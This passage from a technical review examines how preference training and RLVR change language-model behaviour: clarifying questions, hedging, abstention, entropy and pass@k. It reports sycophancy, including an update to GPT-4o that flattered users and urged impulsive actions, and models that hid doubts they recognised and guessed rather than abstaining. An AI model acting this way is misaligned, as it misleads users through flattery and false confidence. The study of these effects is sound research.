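Shaikh and colleagues conclude that preference training reduces these behaviors, and report that PPO lowered their rates by an average of 7.0%. That average hides an increase in clarifying questions, which rose by 15% while follow-up questions fell by 20% and acknowledgments by 16%. In a second model, Mistral 7B, DPO reduced follow-up questions from 20.0% to 16.0% of messages, but raised clarifying questions from 0.47% to 0.93% and acknowledgments from 12.1% to 19.1%.

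The changes in clarifying questions may be due to chance. Each conversation had 22 messages, about half of them from the supporter, so each percentage is based on roughly 1,100 messages. Mistral's rate appears to double, but that is a change from about five questions to ten. The fall in follow-up questions is better supported because it involves far more messages and appears in both models.

A model can also keep asking questions but ask them at the wrong moments. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa,

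κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

where a is the share of turns on which the human and the model agree about using a given act, and c is the agreement expected by chance. For Llama's clarifying questions, κ fell from .14 after fine-tuning to .05 after DPO and .07 after PPO. With so few questions these values are imprecise, but in Mistral, agreement declined for all three acts over ten successive checkpoints of DPO training. Instructing GPT-3.5 to ask more questions didn't solve the problem. Its follow-up questions rose from 10.8% to 42.3% of messages, well above the human rate, and its few clarifying questions matched the human ones slightly less often than chance.

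The preference data may explain the decline in questions. In UltraFeedback, the dataset used for Mistral's DPO training, 13.8% of the preferred responses contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on real conversations, found that language-model assistants asked for or offered clarification in only 2% of their turns. Human assistants in MultiWOZ, a collection of staged conversations about practical tasks, did so at the same rate, so a low rate is not in itself a fault. However, users had to correct the assistant in 18% of their turns with language models, compared with 3% with humans. The tasks were different, so the type of assistant may not explain the whole gap.

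Rifts, a test by the same researchers, uses 1,740 opening requests. Standard models responded appropriately to 96.09% of the requests that needed no question and to 2.22% of those that supposedly needed one. The second figure probably overstates the failure. A program chose the requests by predicting how users would continue the conversation, and they include "What causes tailbone pain?", which can reasonably be answered directly. The test also compares finished models, so it can't show how training changed them.

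Training an assistant to clarify requests can improve how it does so. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) tested an assistant trained to clarify vague requests against its untrained version in an experiment with human users. The trained assistant's results came closer to the intended target, and it asked fewer yes-or-no questions. It also used an average of 2,698 tokens per round, compared with 5,563 for the untrained version, mostly because its internal reasoning was shorter.

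### Confidence and hedging

A model can express uncertainty in its probabilities or in its words, and researchers have found losses in both. A model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. To measure departures from this, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence and calculates the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

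where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models Under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, applied this to the probability of the most likely answer letter. Every assistant they compared with its base model in the Llama and Llama 2 families had a higher calibration error, averaged over seven tasks. Among larger models the difference in accuracy shrank or even reversed, but the difference in calibration remained, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

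Confidence rose at different stages in different models. In Alpaca-Farm, a set of models built on Llama, it rose throughout training. In Zephyr, built on Mistral, it stayed the same during supervised fine-tuning and then jumped during DPO. The fine-tuned Mistral was the only assistant version that kept its base model's calibration. An entropy score over the answer options would probably have detected these changes, because entropy tends to fall as the top option gains probability.

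Users usually see a model's confidence expressed in words rather than probabilities, so Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, counted "weakeners", such as "I'm not sure, maybe", and "strengtheners", such as "I'm 100% certain". They compiled 105 weakeners and 76 strengtheners from model answers and wrote text patterns to detect them. They revised the patterns six times, until hand checks showed more than 90% accuracy.

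When asked to express their certainty, OpenAI's base model davinci and the fine-tuned text-davinci-002 used more weakeners, which express doubt, than strengtheners, which express confidence. The RLHF model, text-davinci-003, used more strengtheners than weakeners, and Llama 2's base and chat models differed in the same way. Across nine deployed models, 47% of the answers with strengtheners were wrong. Entropy in the random-number tests did not differ consistently between OpenAI's three versions, so this is the closest example here of entropy holding steady while expressed uncertainty declined. The comparison is only suggestive because those tests used an unrelated task.

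Zhou and colleagues traced the change to a bias against doubt in the preference data. Weakeners, which express uncertainty, appeared in 5.02% of the responses that annotators rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Strengtheners, which express certainty, were also slightly more common in rejected responses, so annotators did not favor them. A reward model trained on such data gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86. The researchers scored only openings such as "I think it's", without an answer, so the penalty may differ for complete responses.

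Counting only strengtheners, the phrases that express certainty, would miss much of the harm. In an experiment with trivia questions, participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that claimed certainty. A model that stops hedging can therefore mislead people as much as one whose answers claim certainty.

### Abstaining from an answer

Some questions should not get a definite answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks how much of a drug to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. The benchmark counts a response as abstention if it avoids a direct answer, for instance by admitting ignorance or pointing out what is missing. Its main score, recall, is the share of such questions on which a model abstains. This is a behavior rate, unlike the recall used for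 image generators, which measures coverage. A language model judges each response, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

The test combines 20 datasets and six reasons for abstaining, so an average can hide a lack of improvement for one of those reasons. Across the training stages of Tülu 3, an assistant built on Llama 3.1, accuracy and overall abstention improved compared with the base model, but abstention on questions that lacked necessary context did not. The final stage, RLVR, lowered abstention.

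Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained for long reasoning with the ordinary assistants they came from, and found that abstention had fallen by an average of 24% while accuracy had risen. The models' written reasoning often included doubts that were missing from their definite final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally recognize that a problem has no solution but fail to abstain. In many cases, the models can evidently still detect the problem but no longer warn users about it.

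RLVR can discourage a model from saying "I don't know." If a correct answer gets a reward of 1, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" gets 0, guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the guess might be right. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on mathematics in this way and tested them on problems with missing or contradictory information. They instructed the models to write "I don't know" when they had no answer, and counted only that exact reply. On one set of 600 unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply 30% of the time before the training and 8% after.

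They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned 1. If a model estimates a probability u that a problem is unanswerable, and would solve an answerable one with probability s, abstaining now pays better when

u > (1 − u) · s

For s = .5, the threshold is one third. With this mixture, the same model abstained on 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and stayed at 72% on the harder MATH-500. Two of the other three models recovered about as well, but the smallest abstained on only 4% and needed a larger share of unanswerable problems.

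The repaired Qwen model also abstained on 99% of unanswerable factual questions, up from 9%. But the answerable test questions were all in mathematics or physics, so the comparison doesn't show how often the model would refuse an ordinary factual question it could answer. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that a smaller model's abstention, the correctness of its follow-up explanations, and its accuracy on answerable questions all improved during reinforcement learning that rewarded these behaviors. RLVR can evidently strengthen abstention if the training problems include cases that call for it.

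### A Korean model trained to write briefly

A behavior can also decline when developers change something that seems unrelated. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, trained Qwen3.8-27B to give shorter answers with fewer lists and headings. The median answer shrank from at least 1,329 characters to 152. Han then measured two behaviors the training had not targeted: whether the model volunteered required warnings about investments, such as the possible loss of principal, and whether it chose "unknown" for ambiguous questions about social groups.

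Later training stages targeted safety, which here means abstaining on questions of this kind, and compliance, which means giving the investment warnings. The table shows the results for each combination. Accuracy is measured on similar questions about social groups that do contain enough information to answer.

| Training | Required warnings given | Abstention on ambiguous questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
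|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.6% | 81.4% | 88.2% |
| Style | 6.1% | 80.1% | 89.8% |
| Style, safety | not measured | 92.8% | 88.6% |
| Style, compliance | 94.5% | 87.8% | 86.2% |
| Style, safety, compliance | 95.6% | 91.8% | 88.7% |
| Style, compliance, safety | 89.3% | 97.0% | 86.8% |

After style training, accuracy rose slightly, while the number of warnings found by a strict set of text patterns fell by more than three quarters. A looser set showed a similar drop, from 36.4% to 14.0%. The main weakness is in the records, because Han could not confirm afterwards which version of the model had produced each set of investment answers.

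Answer length probably accounts for much of the loss of warnings. When Han asked both the starting and style-trained models for answers of 400 or 800 characters, the gap in warnings shrank from about 22 percentage points to between 3 and 5. At 100 or 200 characters, it was indistinguishable from zero. But shorter answers can still include warnings, since the compliance-trained model wrote less than the starting model at every assigned length and gave the warnings at a rate about 60 to 82 percentage points higher.

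Abstention barely changed during style training. In three separate training runs, the rate of answering ambiguous questions rose by 1.3, 0.5 and 0.7 percentage points, and only the first increase was distinguishable from zero. Training on the original long answers to the same prompts lowered that rate by 1.4 to 1.6 points, so the form of the examples did matter, but Han could not establish which feature was responsible. In one attempt to isolate length, cutting the original training answers short also reduced the share that contained a clarifying question from 33.7% to 8.7%, because the questions and qualifications were often in the text that was cut.

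### Disagreeing with the user

Honest disagreement is especially vulnerable to preference training, since people may prefer a response that takes their side. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, asked four models whether they agreed with 1,152 stereotyped statements. The share of "yes" answers rose from under .4 to over .8 after RLHF, mostly during supervised fine-tuning. Li et al. suggest the cause is sycophancy, a tendency to please or agree with users at the expense of honesty.

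After the same PPO training, the share of wrongful actions that the models failed to identify as wrong fell from 56.8% to 38.3%. Every action in that test was wrong, and the models had to say whether it violated human morality, so "yes" was always the correct answer. A greater tendency to say yes could therefore explain both results. A test that included harmless actions would show whether the models' moral judgment had improved or they had only become more likely to say yes.

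The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Before release, offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness had generally looked good. A small number of users had also tried the update and seemed to like it, based on their ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the user test results.

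These scores measured satisfaction and quality, so the episode does not show diversity rising while a behavior disappears. It does show that a favorable overall score can coincide with a harmful change in one behavior, and here the score may have rewarded the change. The update's training used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company had already said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

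OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its release evaluations tracked sycophancy. After withdrawing the update, the company began adding such evaluations and committed to blocking releases for behavior problems even when user tests look good. OpenAI's account doesn't include the rate of sycophantic replies before or after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how large the change was or how many test prompts would have been needed to detect it.

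## Entropy during reinforcement learning, 2025 and 2026: varied wording, fewer answers

Unlike the researchers who count clarifying questions or hedges, those who train models with RLVR track entropy routinely, although they seldom count behaviors. For each problem, the model writes several attempts, often eight, and the checking program gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO, a widely used version of the method, then calculates an advantage for each attempt:

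advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason to worry when a model's attempts become too similar. The other reason is that the model stops discovering new solutions.

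The usual warning sign is a drop in policy entropy, which is the average token entropy of the model in training. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models without doing anything to keep entropy up. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. Accuracy R and entropy H closely followed a simple curve,

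R = b − a·e^H

where a and b are constants fitted to each model and type of task. Accuracy therefore rises in a straight line as e^H falls, and it can go no higher than b − a, the value at zero entropy. Cui and colleagues describe this as trading entropy for reward, and conclude that training stalls once the entropy has run out.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also links low entropy to less varied responses, and finds worse calibration in models whose entropy fell further. But all of this evidence that low entropy is a bad sign concerns the entropy of tokens, and a model can spread its probability over many possible next words while still solving the problem the same way each time.

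### Tokens, answers and strategies

Token, answer and strategy entropy all use the formula −Σ p ln p, but p means something different in each. For token entropy, p is the probability of each possible next token at one position, and researchers average the result over positions and responses. For answer entropy, p is the share of attempts that end in a given final answer. For strategy entropy, p is the share of attempts that use a given solution method, so a person or a classifier has to identify the method used in each attempt.

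Suppose a model has to find the larger root of x² − 5x + 6 = 0, which is 3. It can factor the expression or use the quadratic formula. Its first token determines which method it uses, and each of the next ten tokens is a choice between two equally good wordings.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Split between the two methods | 50–50 | 90–10 |
| Split at each choice of wording | 90–10 | 50–50 |
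| Strategy entropy (nats) | 0.693 | 0.325 |
| Token entropy (average of 11 tokens) | 0.359 | 0.660 |
| Answer entropy | 0 | 0 |

Token entropy nearly doubles while the model relies increasingly on one method. Even if the rarer method disappeared, token entropy would still be 0.630. Answer entropy stays at zero because both methods give the right answer. Real responses can run to thousands of tokens. In a 5,000-token response, a 50–50 choice of method made at a single token adds only about 0.0001 nats to the average token entropy.

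The entropy of whole responses is no better here, as it rises from 3.94 to 7.26 nats. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) also points out that most possible responses to a reasoning problem are wrong, so high entropy may mainly reflect a variety of wrong ones.

Trained language models can also combine low token entropy with useful variety. In a question-answering experiment in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), GRPO produced the lowest token entropy of the methods compared, but the highest functional diversity and the highest pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct.

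### The experiment in *The Invisible Leash?*

Wu and colleagues measured both token and answer entropy in the October 2026 version of their study. They compared five RLVR models with the models they were trained from, drawing 32 responses to every question in five mathematics tests. The table gives averages across the tests before and after RLVR.

| Model | Accuracy | Token entropy | Answer entropy |
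|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 54.5% → 65.4% | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 |
| DAPO-32B | 43.0% → 61.3% | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 |
| AceReason-7B | 69.2% → 75.2% | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 69.2% → 74.7% | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 |
| AceReason-14B | 75.4% → 79.6% | 0.33 → 0.14 | 0.54 → 0.38 |

Answer entropy fell in every model, but token entropy rose in two and fell in three. Response length doesn't explain the rises, because ProRL's responses shrank from an average of 10,422 tokens to 6,479, while DAPO-32B's grew from 1,426 to 4,989. The two 7B models, Skywork and AceReason, started from the same predecessor. On all five tests, Skywork ended with lower token entropy than AceReason but higher answer entropy, although some of the differences in answer entropy were tiny.

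The training methods may explain why token entropy rose in ProRL and DAPO-32B. RLVR usually limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Both models' methods set separate upper and lower limits, and DAPO raises the upper one. Hao and colleagues found that the upper limit mostly restricts rare tokens in correct attempts, so raising it can slow or reverse the fall in token entropy. If this happened, raising the limit kept the wording unpredictable but did not stop the answers from concentrating. Wu and colleagues compared complete training recipes, so their results cannot confirm the cause.

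More concentrated answers are usually desirable in a mathematics model, because a perfect model has an answer entropy of zero on any question with one correct answer. Answer entropy also includes wrong answers, which can make up most of the variety. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small base model, Qwen3-1.7B, gave an average of 8.94 different answers per problem on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Each AIME problem has one correct answer, so on average at least 7.9 of those answers were wrong. Wu and colleagues also count all unfinished responses as one further "answer", so finishing more of them can change the entropy.

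A fall in answer entropy can therefore reflect learning, loss or both. Suppose a model gives the correct answer in one of 32 attempts and the same wrong answer in the other 31, for an answer entropy of 0.139. The entropy falls to zero whether training makes every attempt correct or removes the one correct attempt. ProRL's gain of 11 percentage points in accuracy suggests that much of its fall in entropy came from learning, but it also lost the ability to solve some questions that its predecessor could solve.

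### When strategy entropy falls, and when it first rises

None of these measurements shows what happened to the models' choice of method. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, studied this in a mathematical model in which many problems share a set of strategies. If strategy z starts with share w₀(z) and solves an average fraction f(z) of the problems, then after an amount of training τ its share is proportional to

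w₀(z) · e^(τ·f(z))

This has the same exponential form as the solution for preference training, with average success in place of the reward. Liu also uses the model to prove that, under certain conditions, every gain in average accuracy makes some problem harder to solve.

In one simulated case, strategy entropy fell from 2.77 to 2.14, reducing the effective number of strategies from about 16 to 8.5, while token entropy rose from 6.85 to 7.27. Liu explains that a model can concentrate on fewer strategies and still spread its probability more widely within each of them, as in the quadratic equation example. The simulation shows that this can happen, but not how often it does in language models. Its token entropies are many times larger than those Wu and colleagues measured.

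Liu derives a curve of the same form as the one Cui and colleagues found, but for strategy entropy, and warns that token entropy need not follow it. Cui and colleagues' measurements are still sound for the training runs they studied, but they don't show that a model with more token entropy has more strategies left to try.

Strategy entropy does not always fall from the beginning. In Liu's model it changes at the rate

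−Cov(f, ln w₀) − τ·Var(f)

where the covariance and variance are weighted by the current shares. At the start τ is zero, so entropy rises first if and only if the covariance is negative, meaning that the more successful strategies tend to be the rarer ones. An appendix by Wu and colleagues contains a convenient example with two responses, where the wrong one has a 90% share and the correct one 10%. Multiplying the odds of the correct response by 9 makes the split 50–50 and raises entropy from 0.325 to 0.693. Multiplying them by 9 again makes the correct response 90% likely, and entropy returns to 0.325. It is now exactly what it was before training, although the two responses have traded places.

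With three strategies, a useful one can become rarer during the initial rise in entropy. If training changes their shares from 80%, 15% and 5% to 50%, 49% and 1%, strategy entropy rises from 0.613 to 0.742 while the rarest strategy loses four fifths of its share. This fits Liu's formula if the rarest strategy is also the least successful on average, though it might still be the best way to solve a few unusual problems.

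### Separating successful from failed attempts

Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, propose to divide entropy according to where it comes from. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the entropy of its whole responses is exactly

H = h(p) + p · H(successes) + (1 − p) · H(failures)

where h(p) is the entropy of a two-way split between success and failure. They then use the chain rule again on successful attempts with valid reasoning, separating the entropy of the strategies from the variety of wording within each strategy. A fall in total entropy can therefore mean that the model makes fewer kinds of mistakes, uses more standard wording, or has fewer correct methods.

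Average token entropy is simpler to split. It equals p times the average in successful attempts plus (1 − p) times the average in failed ones. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B and 7B with six RLVR methods each, and failed attempts had higher token entropy than successful ones in all 12 trained models. This also held when they compared attempts at the same questions, though in two models the difference could have been due to chance.

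Token entropy can fall simply because a model gets more answers right. If successful attempts average 0.2 nats and failed ones 0.4, raising accuracy from 40% to 70% lowers the overall average entropy from 0.32 to 0.26, even if the average within each group stays the same.

Yu and colleagues also grouped valid solutions by strategy and calculated how much of the original effective number of strategies remained after training. Every training method reduced this number, but the 3B models kept between 83.7% and 99.9% of it and the 7B models kept between 85.9% and 96.2%. GTPO, which drove token entropy close to zero early in training, kept the least at both sizes and had the lowest reported pass@64. Extremely low token entropy was therefore informative here, even though the ranking of methods by entropy did not match their ranking by accuracy. The study used one training run per method and one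 model family, and relied on an AI judge to decide whether the reasoning was valid.

This split is an improvement, but the retention score is still a ratio of two effective numbers, so it can stay at 100% when a model swaps one method for another. The sorting step identifies the methods, so a table of each method's share for each problem would show the swap.

Behaviors such as abstaining raise a more serious difficulty. The usual reward treats "I don't know" as a failure, so if a model stops giving that reply, the loss appears as lower entropy among failed attempts. Yu and colleagues generally regard such a drop in entropy as harmless or even beneficial.

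### Rewarding entropy

An obvious remedy is to give the model an extra reward for entropy. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, tried this on Countdown, which asks for an equation that reaches a target number using each of three or four given integers once, and on MATH500, a set of ordinary mathematics problems. The entropy bonus improved results on Countdown but worsened them on MATH500. An entropy penalty had the opposite effect on both.

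Gai and colleagues suspected that the effect of the bonus depended on the number of correct solutions. They counted the distinct correct solutions to 200 problems from each of four tasks and compared each task's average with the effect of the bonus on pass@8.

| Task | Correct solutions per problem | Effect of the bonus on pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | −9.0% |
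| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown-3 | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

A simplified example shows why this could happen. If a model gives the same answer every time it tries a problem and is right on 60% of problems, its pass@8 is also 60%, because eight attempts are no better than one. If a bonus then makes it choose evenly among 20 plausible answers, eight attempts almost always include a correct one when 15 of the 20 are correct, but only 34% of the time when just one is. The four tasks differ in other ways too, so the table doesn't prove that the number of solutions is the cause, but the explanation is convincing.

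Trying to keep entropy high can cause other problems. Hao and colleagues tested two methods that give larger rewards to tokens the model is undecided about. Once entropy had begun to fall, both methods made it fall faster than plain GRPO, because they amplified changes in either direction. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) warns that measures against collapse can instead cause an "entropy explosion", in which the model becomes too random to learn well. In its example, words such as "wait" and "perhaps" were common early in training, but by steps 80 to 200 the responses had settled into templates built on words such as "so" and "let". If "wait" marked moments when the model reconsidered its work, the model may have been losing a useful behavior while entropy was high.

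Gai and colleagues' own remedy raises the advantage of correct attempts and lowers that of incorrect ones, in proportion to how improbable each attempt is. On mathematics tests, it raised single-attempt accuracy by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points over plain GRPO, and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7 points. In a comparison with 8,192 attempts per problem, plain GRPO ended 3.8 points below the base model and the new method 1.6 points above it.

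This is better than rewarding all entropy because it encourages variety only among correct responses. But the extra reward depends on the probability of the whole response, so an unusual phrase can increase it as much as an unusual method.

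## Solved problems and solution methods lost during reinforcement learning, 2025 and 2026

Entropy measures how much a model's attempts vary, not which problems they solve. For that, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k

and the published score is the average over all problems in a test. Nobody knows s exactly, so researchers draw n attempts, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and calculate

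pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. If one attempt in ten is correct, half of all groups of five include it, so pass@5 is .5.

At k = 1, pass@k is ordinary accuracy. At large k, it mainly separates problems that a model solves occasionally from those it practically never solves. A problem with a success rate of 1% has a pass@256 of .92, so training that makes every attempt succeed raises that score by only .08.

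### When base models overtake trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts at each, but the base models usually caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each problem.

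The gap also grew during training. The table shows scores for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model during GRPO training on problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The Omni-MATH scores are for 821 problems kept out of training.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
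| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Accuracy rose mostly in the first 150 steps, and pass@256 fell mostly after that. Stopping early would have kept nearly all the benefit in this run.

In Yue and colleagues' comparison of six RLVR algorithms, all six trained models had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on MATH500, and three of the six did on the held-out Omni-MATH problems. This comparison does not fully support their claim that base models consistently do better at large k. Reduced entropy does not fully explain the narrowing of the range of problems that trained models solve. When the researchers raised a trained model's temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but remained lower than the base model's.

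Guessing probably doesn't explain the base model's lead, even though hundreds of attempts give a weak model many chances to guess the right number. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, 24 of the base model's 25 hardest solved problems had at least one properly reasoned solution, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On the 2024 AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and 4 of 6 for the trained model. These are small samples. Guessing is less likely to explain programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

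The developers of ProRL disagree and, according to Wu and colleagues, argue that the pattern appears only in specialized fields where the base model was already well trained, and that RLVR can substantially extend what a model solves elsewhere. ProRL trains models for much longer than usual and uses several measures to keep them exploring. *The Invisible Leash?*, which shares four authors with ProRL, tested the first version of ProRL-1.5B on Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles. The table shows five of the tasks.

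| Task | Base model, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | Largest number of attempts | Base model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloring a graph with 20 points | 0% | 88.1% | 4,096 | 90.1% | 100% |
| Boxnet (planning) | 2.4% | 9.7% | 16,384 | 34.5% | 49.2% |
| Graph coloring, hard version | 12.0% | 96.0% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Leg counting | 4.0% | 28.0% | 1,024 | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Family relationships | 14.0% | 84.0% | 1,024 | 100% | 88.0% |

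Boxnet is the best evidence for ProRL here, because ProRL's lead was larger at 16,384 attempts than at 1,024. On the 20-point graphs, the base model was still improving and might have caught up with more attempts. ProRL's training on Reasoning Gym data had taught it the expected answer format, which the base model often didn't follow. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and accepted more formats to make the comparison fairer, but they still list better formatting as a possible reason for ProRL's gains.

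On leg counting, ProRL scored 30% with two attempts and still scored 30% after a thousand more, because extra attempts help little when a model keeps repeating the same wrong answer.

### Matching the questions one by one

Two pass@k curves cannot show which problems a model has gained or lost, so Yue and colleagues also listed the solved problems for two tests. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of 30 problems. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On 51 consecutive problems from a programming test, the trained model lost four that the base model had solved and gained one.

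Wu and colleagues did this systematically. They gave both models the same number of attempts at each question and sorted the questions into four groups. Both models solve the preserved questions at least once, only the trained model solves the gained ones, only its predecessor solves the lost ones, and neither solves the rest. Two rates summarize the counts:

retention = preserved / (preserved + lost)

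net change = (gained − lost) / (preserved + gained + lost)

| Trained model | Preserved | Gained | Lost | Never solved | Retention | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 | 94% | −4.9% |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 | 93% | −4.9% |
| AceReason-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 | 98% | −1.0% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 | 97% | −2.1% |
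| AceReason-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 | 99% | −0.6% |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 | 99% | −0.3% |

The two versions of ProRL had identical coverage, each solving 2,436 of the same 3,404 questions, but version 2 solved 12 fewer of the questions the base model had solved and 12 more that the base model had not. AceReason-7B's score on part of LiveBench stayed at 24.0% because it lost two solved questions and gained two others, so its retention was only 83%.

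Some of these differences are bound to be chance, but chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses. ProRL-1.5B-v2's 48 gains and 175 losses are much too lopsided to be explained that way, though Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B's 16 gains and 23 losses could be.

The imbalance also depends partly on how many questions the base models could already solve. ProRL's base model had solved 2,563 questions and left 841 unsolved. Version 2 lost 6.8% of the solved questions and gained 5.7% of the unsolved ones. These rates are fairly close, although the unsolved questions were presumably harder.

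Every trained model in the table could still solve at least 93% of the questions its predecessor could. Most users would gladly accept that in return for more reliable answers, but someone who relied on the model to solve one of the lost questions might not. The retention rate doesn't identify which questions were lost.

Training does not have to cause a net loss. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems by fine-tuning on example solutions and, separately, by DAPO, an RLVR method. With 256 attempts per question, fine-tuning kept or raised the base model's coverage on all six mathematics tests, while DAPO lowered it on four. On Minerva, DAPO scored 40.8% with one attempt and fine-tuning scored 36.0%. With 256 attempts, DAPO scored 55.2%, below both the base model at 63.2% and fine-tuning at 66.9%.

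Fine-tuning also lost some questions the model could previously solve, but its advantage was that it gained more. Across the six tests it gained 101 questions and lost 50. On the 2024 AIME it gained four and lost four, so the score stayed at 63.3%. Yue and colleagues similarly found that a model fine-tuned on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, had a pass@k consistently well above its base model's. They concluded that examples from a stronger teacher can introduce methods the student lacked.

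### Questions solved and then forgotten

Comparing only the start and end of training can miss questions that a model learns to answer and later gets wrong. For *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) saved eight checkpoints while training each of three Qwen2.5 models with GRPO, and eight more while fine-tuning each on examples. Every checkpoint answered each test question once, always choosing the most likely next token. They then calculated

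forgetting score = share correct at some checkpoint − share correct at the last checkpoint

On the three main tests, the score ranged from 6.4% to 56.1%. The abstract describes these as percentages of the final errors, but by this definition they are percentages of all questions. As percentages of the final errors, they are about 32% and 75%.

The highest forgetting score is also misleading because it comes from a model whose final accuracy was 25.3% on GPQA, a science test with four options per question. Random guessing would achieve about the same accuracy. If eight checkpoints guessed independently, at least one would be right on about 90% of the questions, and the forgetting score would be about 65%. Guessing is less likely to explain the mathematics results, where forgetting scores ranged from 6.4% to 29.8%.

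Li and colleagues also compared published models with their predecessors, again using one answer per question. Still-1.5B scored 48.4% on OlympiadBench and its predecessor scored 48.3%. But Still-1.5B gave wrong answers to 8.6% of all the questions after its predecessor had answered them correctly, so it must have gained correct answers on about 8.7%. A wrong answer on a single attempt doesn't mean that a model can no longer solve a problem, and some of these answers may change between right and wrong with small changes in the model.

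Li and colleagues ran a further experiment with 64 attempts per problem, which makes it better evidence of real loss. They compared drawing all 64 from the last GRPO checkpoint of Qwen2.5-7B with spreading them evenly over the eight checkpoints. Spreading them raised pass@64 by more than 19 percentage points on the 2024 AIME, 13 on AMC, another competition, and 4 on the 2025 AIME. This can work because an earlier checkpoint may solve problems that the last one cannot. For example, if one earlier checkpoint solves a problem 10% of the time and the others never do, eight attempts from that checkpoint have a 57% chance of success, while 64 from the last checkpoint have none.

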